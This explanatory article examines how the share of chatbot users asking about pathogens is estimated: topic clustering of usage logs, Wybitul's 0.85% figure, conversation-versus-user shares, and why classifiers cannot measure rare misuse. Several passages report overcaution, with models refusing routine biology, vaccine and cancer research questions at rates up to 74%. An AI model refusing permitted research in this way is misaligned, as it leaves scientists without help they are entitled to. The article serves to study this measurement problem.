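# How many AI users could get help towards biological weapons, and how that share is measured and reported

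## What does the claim about a tiny share of users say?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can explain how a cell divides, help a graduate student work out why an experiment failed, and discuss the viruses that cause epidemics. A small part of that knowledge could also help someone make, obtain or spread a harmful biological agent. AI companies therefore train their models to refuse some requests. They also run classifiers, automated systems that label messages or replies as harmful or harmless and may block them. People who work on biosecurity, the effort to prevent harm from dangerous biology, disagree about how far such restrictions should go. A common claim in this dispute is that only a tiny fraction of users ever ask a chatbot anything that matters for biological weapons.

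The claim can support two opposite conclusions. One is that restrictions have almost no downside, because virology is a niche subject and a model that declines to discuss the riskier parts of virology will inconvenience very few people. The other is that rating a whole model as dangerous misleads the public when the rating is based on something almost none of its users will ever bring up.

### The case that restrictions are cheap

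There is a published estimate for this version of the claim. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that AI companies answer sensitive questions only for users whose identity or credentials they have checked, an arrangement known as trusted access. Wybitul considers the crudest version, in which every question about pathogens triggers a check, and puts the share affected at 0.85%, based on the topics of a million Claude conversations. Wybitul calls the impact on utility "minimal" and notes that an existing set of classifiers already refuses around 0.5% of queries by mistake. The 0.85% figure is based on topics and does not measure danger, and Wybitul does not claim that it does.

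Companies make similar statements about their own products. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests to an older, weaker model if they concerned cybersecurity, concerned biology and chemistry, or looked like attempts to copy the model's abilities. The company said that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure comes from early data that outsiders cannot check, and it combines all three kinds of request. It also counts classifier flags, which mark requests as possibly harmful but do not establish misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would flag harmless requests too.

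Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The switches fell because the company narrowed a restriction that had initially covered almost all biology queries, not because users had lost interest in biology. The share of people affected by a restriction therefore depends on what the company restricts as well as what people ask, so that share alone can't show what people are asking.

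A restriction that affects a small share of users can also do them serious harm, because it affects the same people every time. Even after the August change, Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) gathered complaints from the social network X, including one from a poster with a medical degree who had asked about open questions in cancer research and got no useful answer. Screenshots prove that such refusals happened, but not how often. Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026) measured refusal rates by running 61 routine research tasks adapted from the published literature and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard on 16 combinations of model and surrounding software. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine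 tasks, and many refused them at least as often as the hazardous ones. The tasks are not a representative sample of a biologist's ordinary week, but at the upper end of that range a researcher would lose most of the model's usefulness while the average user noticed nothing.

Some of those researchers switch to another model. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a scientist says that one model declined a question about vaccine design and DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, accepted it. The scientist asks whether the refusal reduced any risk or only moved a user to another model. This is one person's account, but the question is fair.

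### The case that ratings mislead

The opposite conclusion starts from how developers classify their models. Under a model-level threshold, a company tightens its safeguards because of what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. If one user in a thousand would ever use the model's dangerous capabilities, then on this view the rating describes capabilities that the other 999 never encounter.

This argument is harder to trace to a specific text, and it does not include a measured share. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, comes close. It points out that a score taken with the classifiers switched off describes a version of the model that the public cannot use, and it raises the question of how much of the capability users actually receive. But the article is about performance for software developers and makes no claim about how many people ask about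 pathogens.

Some developers would reject the idea that frequency matters here. OpenAI writes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it is unacceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. A company that reasons this way rates a model before there is any usage to count.

Counts of users do exist, but the best-known one is of little help to either side. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that "hundreds" of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the queries concerned poisons, and notes that the newspaper did not fully explain how the queries were detected. Pearl places the episode in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison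 and bioweapon recipes* says the count runs from that summer onwards, which would be about a year. Neither article gives a total number of users to compare with the "hundreds". They must be a minute share of all ChatGPT users, which a defender of light rules could cite. The Decoder also reports that some of them received step-by-step guides which, in the opinion of OpenAI employees, a high school biology student could follow.

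The phrase "tiny fraction" sometimes refers to knowledge rather than users. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* applies it to biological knowledge, arguing that most of it is beneficial and only the tiny fraction that is dangerous needs to be restricted. That may well be right, but we can't infer from it how many users seek the dangerous knowledge, which could be many or none.

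### Shares, and what they are shares of

Each of these numbers is, or should be, a base rate, meaning the share of a stated population that has some property. That population can be made up of exchanges, conversations, accounts or users. An exchange is one message with its reply, and a conversation is a series of exchanges. An account is a registered login, and a user is a person, who may hold several accounts or share one with an office. Writers easily mix up these units. Wybitul's 0.85% appears in the paper as a share of "queries", though the data are conversations. Anthropic counts sessions, and the Journal counted people.

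Counting conversations instead of users can change the reported share tenfold. Suppose that 100 people hold ten conversations each in a month, and that ten of the resulting 1,000 conversations concern pathogens. That is 1% of conversations. If ten different people held them, it is 10% of users, but if one person held all ten, it is 1% of users. A count of conversations is therefore not enough to support a claim about users. The period also matters, because over a year the share of people who have ever asked keeps rising even when the monthly share of conversations stays flat.

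The claim also depends on what counts as a biosecurity-relevant question. Here it means a question whose answer could help someone make, obtain or spread a harmful biological agent, whatever the asker intends. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same laboratory work. Anthropic notes that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A count of biosecurity-relevant questions will therefore include many medical questions.

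Then there is the question of whether an answer makes any difference. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do with other available resources, such as the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn this into a ratio:

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

A value of 1 means that the model added nothing, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If a person could not have done the task at all unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a separate warning flag, because someone harmless has become capable of harm. Because uplift is a comparison, researchers have to measure it by running trials in which a second group attempts the same task without the model.

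### Why novices and trained scientists are counted apart

The ratio also helps to explain why the literature keeps novices and scientists separate. In an invented example, a model's help raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task from 1% to 5%, and a trained scientist's from 50% to 70%. The novice's uplift is 5, compared with 1.4 for the scientist, but the scientist gains 20 percentage points while the novice gains four and still fails 19 times out of 20. Which group should worry a government more depends on how many people are in each and what they want, but a single share of "users" combines the two groups.

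Their numbers and motives differ too. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Transformer adds that the few who do seldom have the biological expertise for it. The worry about novices is that a model could supply that expertise. The same article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "malicious (but otherwise average) people", who he fears may be numerous. Anthropic had this group in mind when it introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic background in science or engineering to develop biological weapons. Unlike a website,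 a model may be able to coach someone through an unfamiliar procedure as it goes wrong.

Trained scientists already have much of what a novice lacks, so a model would save them time or extend what they can do. Those who cause concern are likely to have money and institutional backing. By 2026 Anthropic was giving this group more weight. It cited well-resourced malicious actors as a reason for broadening Fable 5's biology classifiers, and later pointed to US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such people would be a tiny share of any chatbot's users and hard to tell from the vaccine researchers whom the same classifiers block.

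### Six groups inside one claim

"A tiny share of users" can refer to at least six groups of people, and the arguments above move among them without notice.

| Group | What puts a person in it | Can a usage log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Using the service in a given period | Accounts yes, people only roughly |
| Those who ask about biology | The topic | Yes |
| Those who ask about pathogens | The topic | Yes |
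| Those who ask a biosecurity-relevant question | The answer could help someone cause harm | In part, since someone must judge the content |
| Those who gain a new ability | The answer lets them do what other resources would not | No |
| Those who intend harm | Their purpose | No, though it may hold hints |

The first four mostly fit inside one another, with some exceptions (for example, a question about a toxin can be biosecurity-relevant without mentioning any pathogen). The last two do not, because many people gain an ability and use it to treat patients, and a person who intends harm may learn nothing useful. The direct danger comes from people who are in both of those groups.

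Asking a biosecurity-relevant question, gaining a new ability from the answer and intending harm are different things. Suppose a student and a virologist, neither of whom means any harm, both ask which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. Wybitul uses this question to illustrate the grey zone between plainly safe and plainly harmful. Both people have asked about biology and about pathogens. On a cautious reading, both have also asked something biosecurity-relevant, because the answer is useful in vaccine design and might also be useful for causing harm. The student learns what any immunology textbook would have supplied, and can do nothing new in a laboratory afterwards. The virologist, who is trying to explain an unexpected result, may get an idea from the reply that no colleague or search engine had offered, and so gain a new ability to use in developing a vaccine.

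The two questions look identical in the usage log, the provider's stored record of what users sent and what the model answered. The log also includes the time and the account. A company can use it to count topics directly and, with expert reviewers, to estimate how many questions were biosecurity-relevant. It cannot use the log to measure how much ability the model added, because the log doesn't show what the student would have found in the library without the model.

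Intent is no easier to measure, even though people do write about their purposes. Wybitul objects that users can invent any context they type in. A harmful project may also consist of questions that each look ordinary, so the person behind it is counted among people curious about biology and not in any row further down the table.

Close investigation of an account does not always show whether its user means harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published five case studies of biological research that could have supported weapons development, McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The users had got round the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. One was a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal on the chikungunya virus, a kind of research that can have legitimate purposes, according to Tom's Guide's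 *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic had the conversations, the accounts and the evidence of concealment, but could not determine whether the researchers' aims were benign or malicious. It banned the accounts anyway. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because of this uncertainty, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

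## How are biology questions counted in usage logs?

Anthropic's case studies came from close investigation of particular accounts. No company could investigate millions of conversations that closely, so the published figures on what people discuss with chatbots come from software that sorts conversations into topics without a person reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe Anthropic's system, Clio, in *Clio* (2024). Wybitul's figure of 0.85% is based on data that Anthropic produced in this way.

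### From a conversation to a topic

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A language model writes a short summary of each one, under instructions to leave out private details. Suppose a student preparing for an exam asks how vaccines protect people, then asks three follow-up questions. The summary might be "The user wants an explanation of how vaccines produce immunity". Clio then sorts the summary and doesn't use the conversation again.

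Software then groups similar summaries. It turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means picks a set of centre points, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses the number of groups, sometimes many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues found no clear gaps between conversation topics, so the student's question could correctly end up in a group about immunology or one about school biology.

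A model then reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a description. Clio sorts the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start from a few dozen general subjects and work down to thousands of specific ones. One of the general headings is "Explain scientific concepts and conduct academic research", and one of the specific ones is "Explain and analyze cancer immunology research and treatments". A topic's share is the number of conversations in its group divided by the total number of conversations sampled.

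Each conversation goes into only one of the specific groups, which makes biology hard to count because it often comes up during other tasks. A request to improve the English in a paper on influenza is both an editing task and a virology question. To find the most common uses of Claude, Tamkin and colleagues had the model summarise the task each user wanted done. Web and mobile app development was the most common, at over 10% of conversations. Grouping the same conversations by subject matter would have produced different groups.

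Summaries can also omit requests from long conversations. Human reviewers checked 200 summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors were of this kind, in long conversations that covered several topics. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, but a harmless question about a virus, asked in the middle of a long conversation about a spreadsheet, could be left out at this first step.

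### How privacy rules hide the rarest topics

Before analysts see any results, Clio drops every group that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Clio sets minimum sizes because a description can identify people without naming them. Tamkin and colleagues want to protect even a business of 15 people, and a group of one laboratory's questions about one virus would be just as easy to recognise.

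*CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how Clio's results can leak private information, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one small enough to remove. That number is an illustration, not Anthropic's own setting. With a minimum of 50 in a sample of one million conversations, a topic with 49 conversations, or about one in 20,000, would be left out of the results.

The minimum number of accounts matters even more for biosecurity. If three people hold 300 conversations about a single pathogen, Clio could still discard that group of conversations because only three accounts contributed. This rule makes a few persistent users especially unlikely to appear in the published topics, although they are the people a biosecurity analyst would most want to know about.

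Many rare topics never form their own group. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, so a handful of unusual ones join the nearest large group, whose title describes the majority. They still count towards the total for, say, general microbiology, but nobody reading the title would know they were there.

The sample may also be too small. If a service has 700 million users who each hold 100 conversations a year, and 500 of those users ask about biological weapons once, then 500 of that year's 70 billion conversations are about biological weapons. A random sample of one million conversations would contain 0.007 of them on average, so only about one sample in 140 would include any.

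Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent. A published list of topics with no entry for biological weapons therefore doesn't show that nobody asked about them.

Anthropic can see more detail than it publishes. For safety investigations, it runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Staff can also run Clio on conversations about a single subject. In the months before the 2024 US elections, they had Claude pick out conversations related to American politics and ran Clio only on those. The same procedure would work for pathogens, and it would split a topic that appears as one line in the public data into many smaller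 ones.

### How Wybitul arrived at 0.85%

The Anthropic Economic Index is a public dataset about how people use Claude. Wybitul used its second version, which covers one million anonymised conversations from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai. The dataset lists each topic's name and its share of conversations. "Help with agricultural business, research, and technology projects", for example, accounts for 0.15%. The topics come in three levels of detail, and Wybitul searched the names at the most specific level for word fragments.

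| Rule | Fragments |
|---|---|
| Count the topic if its name contains any of these | cell (at the start of a word), genet, genom, microb, bacteria, virus, viral, proteo, protei, immune, neuro, patho, infect |
| Leave it out if its name also contains any of these | nutri, tweet, agric, sexual health |

The matching pathogen topics add up to 0.85% of the million conversations, or about 8,500. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%, or about 29,800. If the biology topics include all the pathogen topics, then pathogen topics account for a little over a quarter of the biology conversations.

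That is a surprisingly large proportion, and the list of fragments helps explain it. "Neuro" brings in neuroscience and neurology, "cell" and "protei" bring in much of general cell biology, and "genet" covers inherited diseases and family ancestry. So a conversation about how nerve cells signal to each other counts as related to pathogens. Some fragments also match terms outside biology, such as "cell" in cell phones, "virus" in antivirus software, and "viral" in viral videos (the exclusion of "tweet" was presumably aimed at topics of that last kind). We can't tell from the total whether the dataset had topics with such names, or how large they were.

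The search also misses some relevant questions. It has no fragment for vaccines, epidemics, toxins or fungi. "Immune" does not match "immunology" or "immunity", so the cancer immunology topic quoted above would not count, while a topic called "Explain how the immune system works" would. The exam student's question about vaccines might or might not count, depending on the word the model used to name the group. The search covers only group names, so it leaves out a virology question that Clio filed under biology homework.

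These errors partly offset each other, but the overcount is probably larger, because neuroscience, genetics and cell biology are much bigger subjects than the ones missing from the list. Anyone with the dataset could check this by reading the matching topics, which Wybitul does not list.

Wybitul calls the case in which every pathogen-related query requires a check "an upper bound on friction", because any real system would be more selective. The bound applies to the inconvenience a badly designed restriction would cause, not to how often people ask Claude about pathogens. The data exclude business plans and the programming interface through which companies build Claude into their own software. Drug companies and university laboratories are more likely than casual users to work through those channels, but the channels also carry a lot of work unrelated to biology, so the pathogen share across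 all of Claude could be higher or lower than 0.85%.

For biosecurity, 0.85% is best read as the rough size of a group of conversations that probably includes most of the biosecurity-relevant questions on those two plans, along with far more questions about neurons, proteins and exam revision.

### What the ChatGPT data add

OpenAI has published larger studies of its own users, but these sort messages into categories that researchers wrote in advance, whereas Clio derives its groups from the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held from May 2024 to June 2025, and used a classifier to assign each message to one of 24 categories. Fixed categories make it easy to compare one month with another, but a topic gets its own count only if it is on the list, and biology is not.

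Most of the categories describe the kind of help a person wants. A student's question about cell division would probably go under tutoring or teaching, which accounts for 10.2% of all messages. A virologist's results might go under data analysis (0.4%), and the resulting manuscript under editing. The classifier's instructions list a question about recent breakthroughs in cancer research as an example of a request for specific information, alongside a question about the name of a song. Adding up the categories that could contain biology would give a large total, but most of the messages counted would be about other subjects.

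OpenAI also sorts messages by work activity, using a list of 332 activities from O*NET, a database of job characteristics that the US Department of Labor supports. This comes closer to counting biology questions, because the list includes researching "biological or ecological phenomena" and analysing biological or chemical substances. But the first of these covers both birdwatching surveys and virology. In its regular Signals data releases, OpenAI reports activity shares only for messages from the United States, and merges rare activities into "Other IWA".

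The first version of Signals used a sample of 100,000 messages a month and added random noise to the counts so that the published figures would reveal almost nothing about any individual message. A topic with a 0.85% share would have about 850 messages in such a sample, which is enough to measure. A topic with a share of one in 100,000 would have about one message, which the noise is designed to hide.

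Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but they mean that the data would not include users whom OpenAI had banned for asking about weapons, or chats about weapons that users had deleted.

The newest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), has figures up to September 2026 for the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Its topics, such as writing and technical help, are too broad for a comparison with Wybitul's 0.85%.

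We also can't assume that Claude's share for biology applies to ChatGPT, because the two services' reported shares for programming differ widely and their shares for biology could easily differ too. Computer programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related conversations on Claude. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the services having different users and partly to the Claude figure covering only conversations that might involve a work task.

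### From a share of conversations to a share of users

These figures are based on conversations, not people. To calculate a share of people, we need to know how many conversations each person has and how the conversations about pathogens are divided among users.

If 1,000 users each hold 100 conversations a year, or about two a week, they hold 100,000 in total. If 0.85% of those concern pathogens, that makes 850 conversations. The smallest number of users who could account for them is 8.5, or 0.85% of users, if each asked only about pathogens in every conversation.

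Now suppose that the 850 are spread at random, so that every conversation has the same 0.85% chance of being about pathogens, whoever holds it. The chance that any one conversation is about something else is 0.9915. The chance that all 100 are about something else is 0.9915 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.43. Everyone else has asked at least once:

share of users who ask = 1 − 0.9915^100 ≈ 0.57

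So the same 0.85% of conversations could come from 0.85% of users or 57% of them. The maximum is 85% of users, if each of the 850 conversations came from a different person.

A single formula covers all of these cases:

share of users who ask = (share of conversations × conversations per user) / (average number of pathogen conversations per user who asks)

The numerator is 0.0085 × 100 = 0.85 throughout. Only the denominator changes.

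| How the 850 conversations are divided | Average per user who asks | Share of users who ask |
|---|---|---|
| A few users ask about nothing else | 100 | 0.85% |
| Each user who asks does so ten times | 10 | 8.5% |
| Spread at random | about 1.5 | about 57% |
| Nobody asks twice | 1 | 85% |

Real usage is probably a mixture. Suppose that 2% of users are biologists or biology students, and that 30% of their conversations count as pathogen-related. They would account for about 70% of all pathogen-related conversations. If the rest were scattered at random among everyone else, about 24% of all users would still ask at least once in the year. So even when a small group asks most of the questions, many people can have asked at least once.

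The result also depends on the assumption of 100 conversations a year. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025 about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week through ChatGPT, or about 26 each. If conversations averaged five messages, each person would have around 270 a year, and the figure for the random case would rise from 57% to about 90%. Over a single month, at the assumed rate of 100 conversations a year, it would be about 7%.

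An average also hides the difference between heavy and light users. If half the users held 10 conversations a year and the other half held 190, the average would still be 100, but the share of users in the random case who asked at least once would fall from 57% to about 44%. That share would be about 80% among heavy users and about 8% among light users.

The limited evidence suggests that topics are not spread randomly across users. Chatterji and colleagues matched a sample of users with public information about their jobs. Technical help, a group of topics that includes programming, made up 37% of work-related messages from people in computer-related occupations, 16% from engineers and scientists, and about 8% from everyone else. Pathogen biology is a much more specialised interest, so it is likely to be at least as unevenly spread. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on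 ChatGPT* (2025) offers weaker evidence from a trial in which the share of casual conversation rose with how much people used ChatGPT. However, many participants had been given daily prompts, which influenced what they talked about.

At 100 conversations a year, 57% is probably too high. But 0.85% is surely too low, because it would require everyone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about pathogens to use it for nothing else. Many people with no interest in biology also ask about an infection when they catch one. A true figure of either 5% or 40% would fit what is known.

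A more precise topic share wouldn't show how many people asked these questions, because the share is 0.85% in every row of the table. A bigger random sample of conversations wouldn't necessarily show it either. If a company samples one conversation in 100, a person who held 50 conversations about pathogens will contribute half a conversation on average, and will usually look the same as someone who asked once or never. Clio counts the separate accounts in each group to check that the group meets its minimum size, but a count of accounts within such a sample has the same weakness.

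The company would instead have to sample users and follow each of them over time. OpenAI already does this for other purposes. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sampled 0.1% of the accounts created between October 2025 and the start of May 2026, sorted their messages into 53 kinds of task, and counted how many kinds each user had tried. Six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many as at the start. The post does not give the share of users who had tried any particular kind. If OpenAI added a category for pathogens and published that share, readers could see directly how many account holders had ever asked about them.

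## How far off can a count of something so rare be?

A yearly figure for how many account holders ask about pathogens would describe a topic, and topics are common enough that a few sorting errors would not change the figure much. If software misfiled one conversation in 1,000, a share of 0.85% might come out as 0.75% or 0.95%. Conversations in which someone seeks help with a biological weapon are far rarer, so software with the same error rate would make many more mistakes than there are such conversations.

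### One hundred conversations in 100 million

A hypothetical service handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Nobody can read them all, so the company runs a classifier. It flags 95% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). That false-positive rate is about the rate of mistaken refusals that Wybitul cites for an existing system.

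| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 500,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 99.5 million |
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 |

Only about 0.02% of the flags are right, or one in 5,300. An analyst who took the flagged share for the harmful share would report 0.5%, which is 5,000 times too high. The general rule, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, is:

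share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × true share) / (sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share))

When the true share is tiny, false flags far outnumber correct ones. Catching every true case would add only five correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

The classifier is still good at blocking. It stops 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, and a flagged conversation is 190 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But we can learn almost nothing from the number of flags about how many conversations are harmful. If harmful conversations rose tenfold, to 1,000, flags would rise from about 500,095 to about 500,945. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.501% would add more flags than that.

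### Why the standard correction breaks down

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they have a correction for it that dates from 1978. It uses specificity, the share of harmless items that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. Specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate, so here it is 99.5%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, start from the fact that flags are a mixture of correct and mistaken ones:

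flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged share is 0.005000945. The numerator is then 0.000000945 and the denominator is 0.945, so the formula gives exactly the right share, 0.000001, or 100 conversations in 100 million.

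That answer is right because we put in the exact false-positive rate, which no company knows. If the company believes the rate is 0.5% and it is really 0.51%, the formula returns about 10,700 harmful conversations. If it is really 0.49%, the formula returns about minus 10,500. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below zero means the assumed error rates are inconsistent with the observed share. The figure of 10,700 is just as wrong, but no one could tell that from the figure itself.

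To measure the false-positive rate, people have to label harmless conversations and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 50 out of 10,000, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.36% to 0.64%. After the correction, the number of harmful conversations could be anything from 0 to about 146,000. To get within 50 of the true figure of 100, the company would need about 86 billion labelled conversations, so it would be less work to read all 100 million conversations directly.

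Collecting more logs does not help either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that once the graded set is very large, the width of the interval depends only on the number of examples that humans have labelled. For common things, a modest number is enough. In one case the model marked 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 labelled examples gave an interval 10 percentage points wide, which would be useless for something that happens once in a million.

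The difficulty arises even with much more common events. Edwards and colleagues analyze a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the ordinary 95% interval includes zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people known not to have the virus.

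A 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem. The researchers found 50 positive results among 3,330 people, or 1.5%, using a test that had given two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) calculated that the true share could be anywhere from 0.09% to 3.51%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that even zero was statistically plausible if the false-positive rate was high enough, although common sense ruled it out. The share of positive results in Santa Clara was about three times the false-positive rate, while the true share in the chatbot example is one five-thousandth of the false-positive rate.

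### What it means to find nothing

Instead of using a classifier, a company could have experts read the records of a random sample of users. If they read the records of 10,000 users and found no harmful case, users outside the sample could still be asking for help towards biological weapons.

Finding no such users in a sample of 10,000 only puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.03% on their true share. If the true share is p, the chance of drawing 10,000 users without a single case is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. Any larger share would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time. On a service with 1.2 billion users, 0.03% is 360,000 people, so the true number could be zero or 300,000 and the sample would not distinguish between them.

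A shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of people examined. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for drug trials in which nobody reported a side effect, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. Thoroughness matters here too, because if the experts recognise only half of the harmful cases they read, the bound doubles to 0.06%, or 720,000 people. To lower the bound to 1,000 people, experts who never miss a case would have to read the records of 3.6 million users and find none.

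Social media companies have years of experience with this problem. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has people label random samples to estimate how often users see posts that break its rules. For the rarest violations, it gives only an upper limit. Meta acknowledges that its labellers make mistakes, so two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Even a low error rate matters when harmful conversations are this rare. A reader who wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 10,000 would flag about 10,000 of them in our 100 million, a hundred times the number of harmful ones.

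### Adding a second model and a human reader

Companies can check classifier flags before treating them as findings, by passing flagged conversations to a stronger model and then passing whatever that model flags to a person. For example, the stronger model might keep 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, and the person might keep 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

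| After this stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Classifier | 95 | about 500,000 | 0.02% |
| Second model | about 86 | about 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Human reader | about 81 | about 50 | 62% |

The person reads about 5,100 conversations instead of 100 million, and most of those left at the end are harmful. The table assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes. Two models with similar training are likely to wrongly flag the same conversations, in which case the second would remove fewer false flags than the table shows.

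Every stage also loses some harmful conversations, and no later stage can recover them. If the classifier had caught 20 of the 100 instead of 95, the human reader would have ended up with about 17 harmful conversations and the same 50 harmless ones. Nothing in those conversations would show that the classifier had missed the other 80. Facebook (2021) made this point about its own hate speech statistics. The share of removed posts that its systems had found before any user reported them had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but the company cautioned that this rate did not show what it was missing.

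To estimate what a classifier misses, reviewers must check conversations it did not flag. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that does this for a social media platform. The system draws a random sample, giving risky-looking items a higher chance of selection, and a language model labels the sampled items. To keep the estimate unbiased, an analyst gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen. A harmful item with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 items, and a harmful item with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000.

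This is the best design for most kinds of rule-breaking, but it works poorly at a rate of one in a million. In our example, the 99.5 million unflagged conversations include five harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any of them. The reviewers would almost certainly find nothing, and by the rule of three the classifier could still have missed up to 30,000 harmful conversations.

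### The error rates that researchers have measured

The 95% and 0.5% in the example are close to published figures for real systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained to stop jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering questions it should refuse. An early prototype withstood attacks from 183 active testers, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, refused over 95% of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

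Anthropic notes in its post about this work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that the rise was not statistically significant. The sample was large enough to show that few customers would be annoyed, but it was far too small for counting misuse. The data could not distinguish a rise of 0.38 percentage points, which is 380,000 conversations in every 100 million, from no rise at all.

Both figures differ somewhat from the rates the correction needs. The 95% applies to attacks written for a test, and people with harmful aims may write differently. The 0.38 points include every added refusal, whether or not the conversation was harmless. Almost all of those conversations surely were harmless, so the figure is a fair guide to inconvenience. But using the total flag rate as the false-positive rate in the formula subtracts it from itself, which gives an estimated true share of zero whatever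 users were doing.

False-positive rates also depend on what people ask. Sharma and colleagues report that the later version raised them more noticeably for chemistry questions. Suppose chemistry makes up 1% of a service's conversations, and the classifier wrongly flags 25% of those and 0.25% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 0.5%. If chemistry rises to 1.1% of conversations, perhaps because exams are coming up, the classifier will produce about 25,000 more flags per 100 million conversations, even with no increase in harmful ones.

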